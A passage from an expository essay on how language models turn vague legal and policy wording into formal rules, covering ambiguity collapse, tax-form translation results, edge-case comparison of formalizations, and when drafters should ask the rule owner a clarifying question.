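A third possibility is that a language model, asked only to translate Rule 1, also writes Rule 2. The officer then loses the decision, as she would if a human builder had written Rule 2, but no builder has made the decision either. A builder who wrote Rule 2 by hand would at least know he had done so and could be asked why.

The same model may lay out the alternatives if the user asks what a term means instead of asking for code. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 whether "vehicle" in the park rule covers bicycles, including children's bicycles. It replied that the answer depends on whether the rule is meant to protect pedestrians, spare the grass or keep out engines. It suggested that the safest reading would exclude all bicycles from the park, though many parks probably mean only motor vehicles. This was a single conversation about a famous example, but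 it shows that the form of the request can affect whether the user sees the alternatives.

Janeček and Sartor recommend using models to suggest readings and arguments to a skilled interpreter, who should accept a reading only for reasons he or she endorses. They urge extreme caution about software agents that act on their own interpretations, and suggest that little Tom would object to a fine from such a system. Their case rests partly on the models' weak reasoning, which may improve. The models' lack of authority is a more lasting objection, because even a flawless argument that bicycles are vehicles would not entitle a model to make rules for the park.

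In March 2026, Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced the term "ambiguity collapse" for a broader version of the problem. It occurs when a model resolves a term with several legitimate interpretations to just one, bypassing the deliberation, negotiation and dispute that people ordinarily use to settle meaning. Unlike silent resolution, it can happen even when the model discloses its reading of a term such as "promptly" in a note, if everyone approves the draft without thinking about it.

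Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks into three levels:

- At the process level, people lose the chance to deliberate, to practise their judgment and to help shape a contested term. A company's policy committee might never discuss whether emotional harm should count, because the draft in front of it already excludes it.
- At the output level, the user acts on a narrowed concept, or on the model's values in place of her own. Judge Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT in an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the unqualified "yes" hid the rival definitions on which the dispute turned.
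- At the ecosystem level, many separate resolutions change the shared vocabulary. If several companies accept the same model's reading of "promptly", later drafters may take it for an established convention.

People and institutions also settle ambiguous words all the time, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues give reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so any tendency to pick one reading is repeated on a huge scale. Scale matters less for a single formal rule, because a human programmer's definition would also govern every case under it, but it matters more if many organisations use the same model to write their rules. They also suggest that people may be more likely to treat a human answer as a prompt for further thought and a model's answer as final. This difference is uncertain, since the teams in the bankruptcy experiment described earlier failed to notice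 errors in tools they had built themselves.

Their remaining reason seems the most convincing. When a court or an agency settles a word, people can usually identify the author, trace the argument and contest the result, none of which is normally possible with a model's draft. But this compares models with institutions, and a lone contractor writing code may not record any reasons either. An organisation can fix much of this by naming someone to approve each reading and recording why.

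Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often select one interpretation to be useful, and they treat collapsing an ambiguity as a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they list. Their conceptual paper uses examples and case studies to explain what could go wrong, but does not measure how often models collapse an ambiguity or how often harm follows.

### Arguments for settling early and for leaving a term open

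A fixed meaning lets people plan. A provider with a 72-hour limit can work out how many staff it needs on call over a weekend, and a user knows when she can complain. But a definition in a program makes only the program's verdict predictable, and a court may read the word differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky of an automated assistant run by the US tax authority. Taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and learn later that the courts disagree.

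Settling a vague term early can also make treatment more equal. Two officials may disagree about whether identical houses are hard to heat. A threshold for heating bills would give both households the same answer, but this is fair only if the threshold reflects the differences that matter. A pensioner who keeps her bills low by living in a single room would lose the benefit, even though her house is very hard to heat.

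Many organisations write formal rules only so that they can automate decisions. A provider with thousands of incidents a month cannot hold a meeting about each one. But a program can decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person, so an organisation can leave a term open without reviewing every case by hand. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge*, however, argues that fully automating this kind of reasoning is unsound, because the program could then defend only the interpretations its programmers had anticipated. An organisation might reasonably accept that limitation for a low-stakes rule, such as one about overdue library books.

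The usual argument for leaving a term open is that cases will arise that the drafter did not foresee, and Hart's account of such cases applies to programs as well as statutes. The person handling the case will know facts that the drafter could not have known, but she may also have ten minutes, no legal training and forty other cases waiting. A builder can also revise a definition after an unforeseen case, which weakens the argument for leaving everything open. But someone has to notice the case first, and people have no reason to look for it when the program returns a confident verdict.

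Drafters may also choose a vague word to make the reader exercise judgment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that some vagueness can improve even traffic rules. Evidence from streets with fewer markings and signals suggests that drivers who are less sure of the rules slow down and watch one another more closely. Similarly, a provider told to act "promptly" has to consider how urgent each incident is, whereas one with a 72-hour limit may wait until just before it expires. However, the wrong person may end up making the judgment. A drafter may have intended an experienced security officer to decide, but the program may send the question to a clerk who can only choose between two answers.

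Finally, a vague word may be all that the drafters could agree on. Diplomats write deliberately vague clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of "coalition fracture", in which a system gives a shared word one fixed meaning and exposes a disagreement that people could live with while the word was vague. Suppose a consumer group wanted notice within 24 hours, the provider wanted a week, and both accepted "promptly". If a model translates "promptly" as "within 72 hours", it sets a deadline that neither side agreed to.

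But the disadvantages of this kind of compromise usually fall on the people subject to the rule. The users affected by an incident learn what "promptly" means only after a dispute. It may be better for the drafters to face their disagreement before the program goes live, even if the agreement then collapses. The drafters should make that decision, rather than the model in its draft.

### A case where officials had already settled the meaning

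Tax forms show how well a model can translate a rule after officials have done most of the interpreting. In *Law and Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues had models turn 26 US federal and state tax forms into executable code. They worked from the forms and their official instructions instead of the statutes because the instructions require much less legal interpretation. Officials had already restated the general rules written by legislators and regulators as concrete steps for ordinary taxpayers.

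The model wrote a small function for each computed cell on a form, based on the instruction for that cell. A test program then ran the functions on worked tax returns and compared every cell with the expected value. Whenever a cell was wrong, the model rewrote its function, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. The final test used 51 returns that accountants had written and that the model had not seen during this process.

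With GPT-6, the resulting code got every cell right in all 51 returns. The percentages for tax year 2024 are consistent with a set of 51 returns, and GPT-6 also scored 100% on that year's set with a single translation and no repair. Repair made more difference for tax year 2025, where the percentages are consistent with a set of 40 returns. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every cell correct. In self-debugging, the model revises its program after test runs without being told which functions to fix.

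| Model | Single translation | Self-debugging | Repair of individual cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (Medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Han and colleagues contrast the 100% with the 66% that GPT-6 scored when it calculated returns directly, with web search but without writing a program. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 66% and the other scores without a program are consistent with a test on 50 returns.

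The results are good evidence that a strong model can accurately translate rules whose meaning is already settled. They do not show that all of the code is right, because the test returns ran only about 73% of its branches (the alternative paths through the program). They also provide little evidence about open terms.

One reason is that people often answer the hard questions before the calculation starts. Of the 1,847 cells on the 26 forms, 1,021 are raw inputs. For a business expense, for example, someone decides whether it was "necessary" and then enters an amount of money on the form. The code only does arithmetic with that amount.

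Tax instructions also provide a standard for finding mistakes. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with a reference program. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found examples where the other seven gave different results. Claude's code was wrong in six of those seven. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong, because it gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000. If two programs set different limits for a vague term like "promptly", there is no such standard for deciding which one is mistaken.

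Worked examples would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a company has ruled that a notice after 10 hours was prompt and that one after 200 hours was late. Any limit from 10 hours up to just under 200 fits both decisions, so a draft with a 72-hour limit would pass the test unchanged. A reviewer might then think the examples had confirmed 72 hours, although they fit 24 hours or a week equally well.

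The study does support dividing the work as the tax authorities do, where people with authority settle the terms in ordinary language and a model then translates the result. Someone first has to work out which terms need settling.

### Four questions for each open term

A reviewer can sort the open terms in a rule with four questions. They organise the considerations above and are not a tested method.

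1. **Does an authoritative definition exist?** Look in the rule itself, and then in any law or earlier decision that binds the rule owner. If a definition governs this use of the word, use it and cite it. A definition of the same word in an unrelated rule doesn't count.
2. **Would different readings change a verdict?** Try each plausible reading on the kinds of case that actually occur. If the verdicts never differ, choose the simplest reading and move on. The foundling's date of citizenship is close to this kind of term, since it matters only for the time between birth and discovery.
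3. **What would a wrong verdict cost?** If errors are cheap, visible and easy to reverse, settling the term in advance is attractive. If they are serious, permanent or hidden from the people they affect, a person should decide the doubtful cases. The stakes can also affect how open a term is in practice. *The challenge of open-texture in law* counts the resources that people bring to challenge a definition among the forces acting on a term's openness. A word that causes no trouble in a two-dollar refund may become fiercely disputed when a large fine depends on it.
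4. **Who may decide?** The rule owner may fix a meaning for every case, or the drafters may have left the judgment to whoever handles each one. Writing the first draft gives neither a programmer nor a model that authority. If nobody with authority is available, the program can return a qualified answer, as the nationality program did.

The policy in the running example does not define "promptly". A model may have borrowed 72 hours from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but that is the limit for reporting a breach to the supervisory authority. The regulation gives no number for telling affected people and requires only that it be done "without undue delay". The reading matters, as the notice sent after 54 hours showed. A late warning gives a thief more time, while a hasty one may contain mistakes or alarm people whose data is safe. The rule owner should decide. If the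 drafters forgot to give a number, the owner can choose one and the program can apply it. If they wanted flexibility, the owner might accept every notice within 24 hours, reject every notice after 30 days, and name someone outside the response team to judge the rest.

"Harm" requires two decisions, which can go to different people. One is which kinds of harm count. The rule owner should settle this in advance because it is a question of policy that affects every incident. Wrongly leaving out emotional harm is a worse error than wrongly including it, because the affected users hear nothing, don't know they have grounds to complain, and may never expose the mistake. If the definition wrongly includes emotional harm, the provider sends unnecessary notices, which people can at least see. The broader reading is therefore probably safer while the owner is deciding.

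Whether a particular user's distress is serious enough to count depends on the facts of her case, but the provider has to decide whether to notify her before it can know those facts, such as whether she is losing sleep. The rule owner could approve a practical trigger for notification, such as the exposure of private messages or medical records, and leave the question of actual harm to whoever hears a later complaint. The trigger is an approximation, like the heating bill, but the rule owner has chosen it and it does not determine the outcome of a complaint.

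"Reasonable steps" should stay open, since the drafter appears to have delegated the judgment on purpose. The condition can be handled as the nationality program handles the Secretary of State's judgment, so that it holds when a named person has judged the steps reasonable. That person should not be someone who took the steps, and should judge them by what the incident team knew at the time. The password reset and credit monitoring in the model's draft can still go on the team's checklist, as long as ticking both boxes isn't treated as proof that the provider complied.

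## Finding hidden choices in the text and between formalizations

The four questions only help with terms that a reviewer has already noticed. To find the others, the reviewer can search the wording of the norm, which takes little effort and can be done before anyone writes a formal rule. The reviewer can also have several models formalize the norm and look for cases where their versions give different results.

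### Searching the wording

A program can search a norm for a list of words that are often vague, such as "reasonable", "promptly", "adequate" and "significant". In the running example, it would highlight "promptly" and "reasonable", and also "harm" if the list included such an ordinary noun. It would miss "notify", although a provider and a user may well disagree about whether an email in the user's spam folder notified her. It would also miss "limit it", because that ambiguity comes from the sentence's structure.

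Such a list also produces false alarms. The policy may define "significant" three pages earlier, or "reasonable" may appear in an introduction that imposes no duty. A reviewer who has dismissed many harmless highlights is likely to dismiss the next one without much thought.

A language model can take definitions and context into account, so asking one to find the open terms should work better than using a list. But the models Su and Cardie tested also called many clear questions ambiguous. A prompt might reduce these false alarms by requiring the model to support each claim with a case and two defensible verdicts on it. If the model can't produce such a case, or produces one that would never occur, the reviewer can drop the term. This requirement would not help with terms the model overlooks.

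*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that uses a computational grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a structurally ambiguous sentence. It certifies a model's formula if the formula is logically equivalent to at least one of those readings. If the sentence has two readings, a formula for either would pass, so the model may still have chosen one without saying so. The derived readings are more useful than the certificate, because a reviewer who sees two that are not equivalent knows there was a choice. The method does not work for vague words, because the grammar does not determine how many hours "promptly" allows.

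### Linking each part of the formula to its words

Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, built a tool that displays, beside the finished formula, which part of it came from which phrase. The tool translates engineering requirements into temporal logic, which has operators for time: G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of the test sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b holds immediately or one step later:

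G( a → (b ∨ X b) )

The tool instead required b exactly two steps later:

G( a → X X b )

A third reading, which seems at least as natural, requires b at both of the next two steps. If a is an incident, b is an open helpline and each step is a day, the tool's formula requires an open helpline only on the second day after an incident, while the third reading requires one on both days.

The tool showed the phrase "b must hold in the next two steps" next to X X b, so a user could see the choice, replace that piece and have the sentence translated again. Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult, and at least nine of them were ambiguous. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the tool matched the expert's meaning for 16 sentences on the first translation and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. However, Cosler and colleagues apparently did the editing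 themselves, with the experts' intended formulas to check against. The experiment shows that users can correct a piece once they know it is wrong, but not that someone who reads "in the next two steps" beside X X b will notice the choice.

Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), now offers a similar display for whole policies. It extracts formal rules from a company's documents and uses them to check a chatbot's answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service produces a "fidelity report" that links each rule and variable to numbered statements in the source and explains how those statements justify it. If the report linked a 72-hour rule to a statement that contained only "promptly", a reviewer could see that the number did not come from that statement. The report also gives overall scores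 for coverage and accuracy, but these could stay high even if one number among two hundred rules were invented, so the links deserve more attention than the scores.

These links will not reveal a dropped qualifier, because the formula has no symbol for it to link to. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes checking for such omissions by assessing how well the formula covers the original sentence's clauses.

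Another popular check is poor at finding silent choices. In the roundtrip method of *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model translates the formula back into English and then formalizes that English again, and a solver compares the two formulas. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that the two formulas were equivalent at the first attempt for 135 of 144 requirements. But if the model first formalizes "promptly" as 72 hours, the English version will say "within 72 hours" and the second formula will also contain 72 hours, so the formulas will match even though the original rule gave no number. The roundtrip paper also suggests adding a check based on natural-language inference, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. This could catch the number, since "within 72 hours" does not follow from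 "promptly".

### One exception and two formulas

A reviewer who misses a choice in the text may still notice it when two formalizations give different verdicts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) presents a method for finding every such difference and tests it on European Union law.

One of their cases comes from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that sort individual people by biometric data, such as the geometry of their faces, to infer their race or certain other traits. The prohibition does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This wording leaves unclear whether all law-enforcement use is exempt, or only use of lawfully acquired data.

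In a reduced version of the case, r is true when a system categorises people by race, l when the use is for law enforcement, and a when the data was lawfully acquired. The two readings then become:

(A) Prohibited ↔ r ∧ ¬l

(B) Prohibited ↔ r ∧ ¬(l ∧ a)

If r is false, neither formula prohibits the system. If r is true, there are four combinations of the other two facts:

| Law enforcement (l) | Lawfully acquired data (a) | Formula A | Formula B |
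|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| No | Yes | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Yes | Yes | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Yes | No | Not prohibited | Prohibited |

The formulas differ only in the last row. With ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is true", the result is:

A ⊕ B = r ∧ l ∧ ¬a

The combination r, l and not-a is an edge case, meaning a minimal set of facts on which two formalizations of the same norm give different verdicts (technically, a prime implicant of A ⊕ B). The formulas disagree whenever these three facts hold, but dropping any one of them removes that guarantee. For example, if the case doesn't specify how the police got the data, they may have got it lawfully, and then the formulas agree.

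Keeping each edge case minimal keeps the list of results short. If the formulas also mentioned ten facts that made no difference here, such as whether the system has a medical use, there would be 1,024 complete combinations in which r and l are true and a is false, but still only one edge case. To find the edge cases, Vernie and Grabmair use the solver Z3 to search for a combination on which the formulas give different results. Their program removes each fact that isn't needed to produce the difference, excludes the resulting pattern, and searches again until no differences are left.

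When two formalizations disagree, it is also useful to know which is stricter. B also prohibits every system that A prohibits, so a company that chooses A has chosen the more permissive rule. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, order a model's candidate formulas by this kind of logical strength instead of only checking whether they are equivalent. A solver determines the order, but a language model still has to judge how each formula relates to the original sentence.

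### Trees that use different concepts

Formulas A and B use the same three letters, but two models asked to formalize an article will rarely choose the same concepts or level of detail. Most of Vernie and Grabmair's method deals with this problem, and they explain it with an invented rule that lets an organisation keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure from the person, but doesn't make clear whether one is enough.

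Each formalization in their method is a tree. The root is the legal consequence, in this example that the organisation may keep the data. Each branching point combines the answers below it with a logical operator such as "and" or "or", and the leaves are conditions that someone must judge true or false. Under the first tree, the organisation must delete the data if either ground applies, and under the second, only if both do. The second tree also splits the erasure request by the two channels through which a person can make it.

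A language model then matches the trees by grouping nodes that stand for the same concept, with at most one node from each tree in a group. Five concepts in the example match, and the two channels do not. The deepest matched concepts on each branch form the interface, the set of yes-or-no variables on which the program compares the trees. Here they are the legal basis (b), the expired period (p) and the erasure request (e). The program ignores the channels and treats the request as a single fact. The two trees become:

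Tree 1: Keep ↔ b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

Tree 2: Keep ↔ b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

The formalizations disagree in two edge cases, where there is a legal basis (b) and exactly one of the grounds for deletion (p or e) applies.

Because the comparison ignores whatever lies below the interface, Vernie and Grabmair report its coverage, the share of each tree's concepts that lie on or above the interface. This is 5/5 for the first tree and 5/7 for the second. For the pair, they take the geometric mean, √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85. Low coverage makes trees look alike because little is left to compare. Among pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97% were equivalent, so they exclude pairs below 0.4 from the main analysis.

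For each edge case, the program also looks for the root cause, the deepest matched concept on which the two trees must give different answers. In the example, the root cause is the condition for deletion, so a reviewer knows which part of the trees to read. Finally, a model turns the edge case into a short story. A hospital has a statutory basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records? The first tree gives "no" and the second gives "yes". A lawyer can answer the question without reading any logic.

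A pair of trees may have thousands of edge cases, so Vernie and Grabmair group those with the same root cause and the same pattern of operators, and write a story only for the case with the fewest facts in each group. This is sensible, but it can hide a distinction. The two edge cases about keeping data would fall into one group, so the lawyer would see only the hospital story or its counterpart, in which the patient asks for erasure before the period has expired. She might think an expired period is enough for deletion but a request alone is not. Neither tree contains that rule, and a single story would not reveal that she has it in mind.

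### Nine models and ten provisions

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models from different companies formalize ten EU provisions, including the data-protection rules on lawful processing and erasure, the ban on unfair contract terms and the rules on state aid. They chose provisions with several interacting conditions that a reader can mostly understand without the rest of the law. This produced 90 formalizations and 360 pairs, of which 304 met the coverage threshold. In about half of those, the two formalizations were equivalent, meaning they gave the same verdict on every combination of the shared facts. For each pair that disagreed, the program listed between 1 and 58,283 edge cases.

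The share of pairs with a disagreement ranged from 32% for Qwen 3.5 to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't rank the models by quality, because a model that avoided a mistake made by the other eight would disagree with all of them. The share also varied by at least 50 percentage points from one provision to another.

Trees that shared more concepts had about as many edge cases as trees that shared fewer. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of edge cases was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that two drafts agree because they contain the same headings. Replacing one "and" with "or" can change the verdict on many cases without changing any heading.

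Eight of the models split evenly on the exception in Article 5. The formalizations by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited a racial categorisation system for the police in the edge case, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did not. The ninth model's tree did not contain the relevant choice. Lawyers also disagree about this wording. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, whereas the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks the wording supports a narrower reading. Anyone who approved just one of the eight drafts would have taken a side in this dispute, probably without knowing it existed.

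The story written for this edge case was less clear than the logic. It describes a company, SecureBio, whose system is "not used for labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", but includes nothing about whether the police obtained their data lawfully. It also mentions a medical use that has nothing to do with the exception. A lawyer might reach a verdict for reasons unrelated to the disagreement between the trees. Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge that they did not measure how faithfully the stories represent the edge cases.

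Other disagreements were due to mistakes. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term drafted in advance always counts as not individually negotiated, and a seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if it was drafted in advance and the seller failed to prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair's test case is a gym manager who improvises a clause during a sign-up meeting and cannot prove that the customer negotiated it. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classified the clause as unfair, but Kimi's did not, because nobody had drafted the clause in advance. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version is wrong, since the burden of proof is a procedural safeguard and not an extra requirement. Reviewers can use edge cases to find where to look, but someone still has to decide whether each case comes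 from an open term or a translation error.

### Choices that the comparison misses

Comparing formalizations produces no edge case if they all contain the same error. For the gym clause, GLM-5.1 and Kimi both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated". Under the directive, advance drafting is only one situation in which a term counts as not negotiated, and there can be others. Comparing the two trees would not reveal this mistake, and Vernie and Grabmair found it by reading them.

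The results also depend on the model that matches the nodes. Vernie and Grabmair ran each of three models five times on three provisions, and only Claude Opus 4.6 grouped the nodes consistently for every provision. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake. When they inspected the matches, they found them mostly accurate, but the model had separated some nodes that they thought belonged together. They argue that an answer key would be hard to build because two legal experts would probably match the nodes differently.

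The models that wrote the trees received only the text of a single article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidance or court decisions, all of which a lawyer would consult. Some of the disagreements might disappear with that material, so the figure of about half may be too high for a well-prepared formalization. It could also be too low, since more material gives the models more to interpret.

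The method does not test vagueness inside a leaf, which is its most serious limit for anyone concerned about terms like "reasonable" and "promptly". The models were instructed not to break down general legal concepts. If two trees both contain the leaf "good faith", the program treats it as one fact that is either true or false, without examining what good faith requires. Two formalizations of the running example that both ended in "prompt notice" would agree perfectly. Spelling out the deadline might not help. Suppose one tree has "within 24 hours" below "prompt notice" and the other has "within 72 hours". If the matching model groups these two leaves, they become a single variable and the difference disappears. Otherwise, they fall below the interface and the program ignores them.

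A solver can handle such deadlines if the drafts contain numbers. Take two versions of the running example. The first counts only physical and financial harm and allows 72 hours, and the second also counts emotional harm and allows 24. They disagree in two kinds of case:

- The user has suffered harm of any kind, and the notice came after more than 24 hours but no more than 72.
- The user has suffered only emotional harm, and the notice came after more than 24 hours.

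The notice sent after 54 hours to a user with emotional harm belongs to both groups. Changing the first draft's limit to 24 hours would not make the verdicts agree, because that draft would still ignore emotional harm. The rule owner has to decide both what the time limit is and whether emotional harm counts.

A solver can't do the same for "reasonable steps" if both drafts leave it as an open predicate. Finding no edge cases then doesn't show that anyone knows what the term requires. A reviewer should list the open predicates that all the drafts share and examine them by hand.

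### Comparing drafts with official rules and expert judgment

Comparing language models' formalizations with an official one can reveal errors that all the language models share. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) uses the decision models behind a Dutch government website where people can check whether an activity, such as building a wind turbine, requires a permit or a notification. Experts wrote these decision models, and Graus had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 of them from the legal text, with five attempts under each of four conditions.

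When GPT-5.1 received only a rule's text and a sample from another rule, its versions required about one and a half times as many facts as the official ones. Each additional fact may be a condition that the officials did not think the law contained. In two other setups, Graus supplied the official list of inputs and possible outcomes, so the model only had to write the logic connecting them. This let him run both versions of 58 rules on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in total. On average, the two versions of a rule gave the same result for 51% to 53% of its combinations.

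Nearly half the verdicts differed, but this is not an error rate, because Graus did not sort the differences into mistakes and defensible readings. The average also counts rare combinations as heavily as common ones. In 17 of the 24 rules that determine an activity's legal category, the official version contained a placeholder that is always false, so it did not really decide anything. Excluding those 17 raised agreement on that type of rule from about 43% to 57%.

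His examples support the finding that similar structure does not guarantee similar verdicts. For a rule about reporting wind-turbine noise, the generated version scored 0.85 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, but agreed with the official version on only 30% of combinations. The generated version of a rule about alarm systems scored only 0.37 but agreed on every combination, because the steps GPT-5.1 had left out never affected the result.

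The five attempts at each rule also used different samples, chosen at random from other rules of the same type. In the condition with the most information, at least one attempt fully matched the official version for 19 of the 58 rules, although average agreement was far lower. The sample did not affect what the law required, so changing it should not have changed the verdict. A reviewer without an official version can still swap the sample in the prompt and check whether any verdict changes.

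Most rules have no official formalization, so people often rely on other models to review a draft. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one model draft a factual scenario, a rule tree and a list of facts for articles of the General Data Protection Regulation. Four other models scored the scenario, syntax, logic and legal accuracy, and the first model revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100. People with experience in AI and legal reasoning then examined 120 of the 400 samples that had passed, and a legal expert reviewed their findings.

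Some rule trees that had passed were coherent and executable but legally wrong. In one scenario, a manufacturer hires an occupational health service to examine its workers. The service may lawfully process their medical data, but the manufacturer's personnel department also wants their anxiety scores and medication lists. The rule tree treated the health programme as a single activity, so the exception for medical professionals also covered the personnel department. The drafter had asked whether the programme was lawful, but the regulation requires a separate answer for each organisation and purpose. In the notation of the running example, it had written Lawful(programme) instead of Lawful(organisation, purpose). The error did not come from a vague word. A reviewer can look for such errors by asking whose conduct each predicate describes, and for what purpose.

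Averaging the scores weakens the review. A sample could receive 95 from three reviewing models and zero for legal accuracy, and still pass with an average of 71. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the model meant to extract facts sometimes returned none, which made the rule produce the expected answer, "false".

The study's examples show that errors of this kind can pass four automated reviewers, but the study does not provide a failure rate. The human reviewers selected the 120 samples because they seemed clear and unambiguous, each reviewer judged different samples, and the paper does not report how many were wrong.

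### Why agreement does not show that a term is clear

Several tools translate the same text more than once and use how much the translations agree as a measure of confidence. Cosler and colleagues' 2023 tool queried one model three times and displayed the most common result. AWS uses several different models and defines confidence as the percentage of them whose translations are equivalent. If agreement falls below the customer's chosen threshold, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows at most two competing readings, with at most two scenarios in which they differ.

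AWS applies this vote to the questions people ask a chatbot and to its answers. The documentation does not describe a similar vote for extracting the rules from the company's policy. Suppose the extraction turned "promptly" into "within 72 hours". An employee asks whether a notice sent after 50 hours was prompt, and the chatbot says yes. Every model will translate "50 hours" the same way, so the service can report full confidence and a valid answer even though the vote did not check the doubtful number, which is the 72 hours in the rule.

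Customers can also remove an ambiguity warning without resolving the ambiguity. AWS advises them to write more detailed variable descriptions when the models disagree too often. This helps when the models disagree about whether "2 years" means 24 months. But a description such as "set promptNotice to true if the notice went out within 72 hours" would also make the models agree, and it would define "prompt" in a place that reviewers of the formal rules may never read. Variable descriptions therefore need the same approval as the rules.

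Agreement between runs of one model doesn't show that a term is clear, because it measures how consistently the model chooses one reading, not how many competent readers would accept another. If a model chooses 72 hours in nine runs out of ten, three independent runs would all give 72 hours about 73% of the time, even if the company's lawyers were evenly divided between 24 hours and 72.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Eight models split evenly over Article 5, so a reviewer who picked two of them at random would have had about a 43% chance of getting the same answer from both. With three models, the chance of a unanimous answer would still have been about 14%. Models trained on similar texts may also all share a habit that many lawyers would question, in which case adding more of them doesn't help.

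Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one model found a different way to formalize the norm, even if it was a bad one. A reviewer can therefore learn more by asking for different readings than by repeating the same request. One model could formalize the strictest reading of the policy that a careful lawyer would defend, and another the most lenient. If the first sets a limit of 24 hours and the second a week, the reviewer can ask the rule owner how to treat notices sent after 24 hours but within a week.

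## Asking the rule owner a question that settles the matter

A rule owner who learns that two drafts give different results for a notice sent after three days can often settle the point in a minute. But someone has to decide that the difference is worth asking about, word the question, and then change the formal rule correctly to match the answer. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023), an early study of how language models can resolve ambiguity by asking, separated these three tasks. Models seldom ask unless told to, and even when they ask, they can fail at any of the three.

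### When a question is worth its cost

Many ambiguous sentences have one reading that almost everybody intends. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston", where "Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. They therefore let each model ask questions about only a limited share of the inputs, such as 10%, and measured how much its results improved when it asked about the inputs it was least sure of.

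The method has the model write a question and then invent ten replies from imaginary users. For example, when the question was whether a user asking about Whitney Houston's Grammy Awards meant awards or nominations, 80% of the imaginary users meant awards. The method measures how much the replies vary by their entropy, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The entropy for the Grammy question is about 0.72 bits. The model asks first about the inputs with the highest entropy.

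If a model can ask about only 10% of inputs, choosing them at random should capture about 10% of the improvement from asking about every input. The new method captured between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task. The abstract's claim that it doubles the gain from random choice holds for only one of the six. The models (GPT-3 and Llama 2) are also very old, and the tasks were answering factual questions, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

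For a formal rule, the spread of imaginary replies can mislead in the same way as agreement between drafts, because a model can interpret a word consistently even when lawyers dispute its meaning. Entropy also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, which a drafter can include with simple arithmetic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drafter thinks the owner is 70% likely to want one reading of "promptly" and 30% likely to want another. Using the wrong reading would cost 100, and putting a question to the owner costs 10. If the drafter simply picks the likelier reading, the expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. Asking costs 10 and removes the risk, so it saves 20. If the chances are 95% and 5%, the expected cost of not asking is only 5, and asking loses 5. In general, a question is worth asking when

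(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability of the likelier reading, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of the question. With these costs, the drafter should ask unless she is at least 90% sure.

She will rarely know p precisely, but she may know whether she is 90% sure. The cost of an error is often the more important number, because a formal rule repeats the same error in every case it covers. Errors may also differ in cost. If the reading with a 5% probability requires telling users with emotional harm about an incident, and wrongly ignoring that reading would cost 400, the expected cost of not asking rises to 20 and the question is worthwhile again.

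### Models that were told to ask

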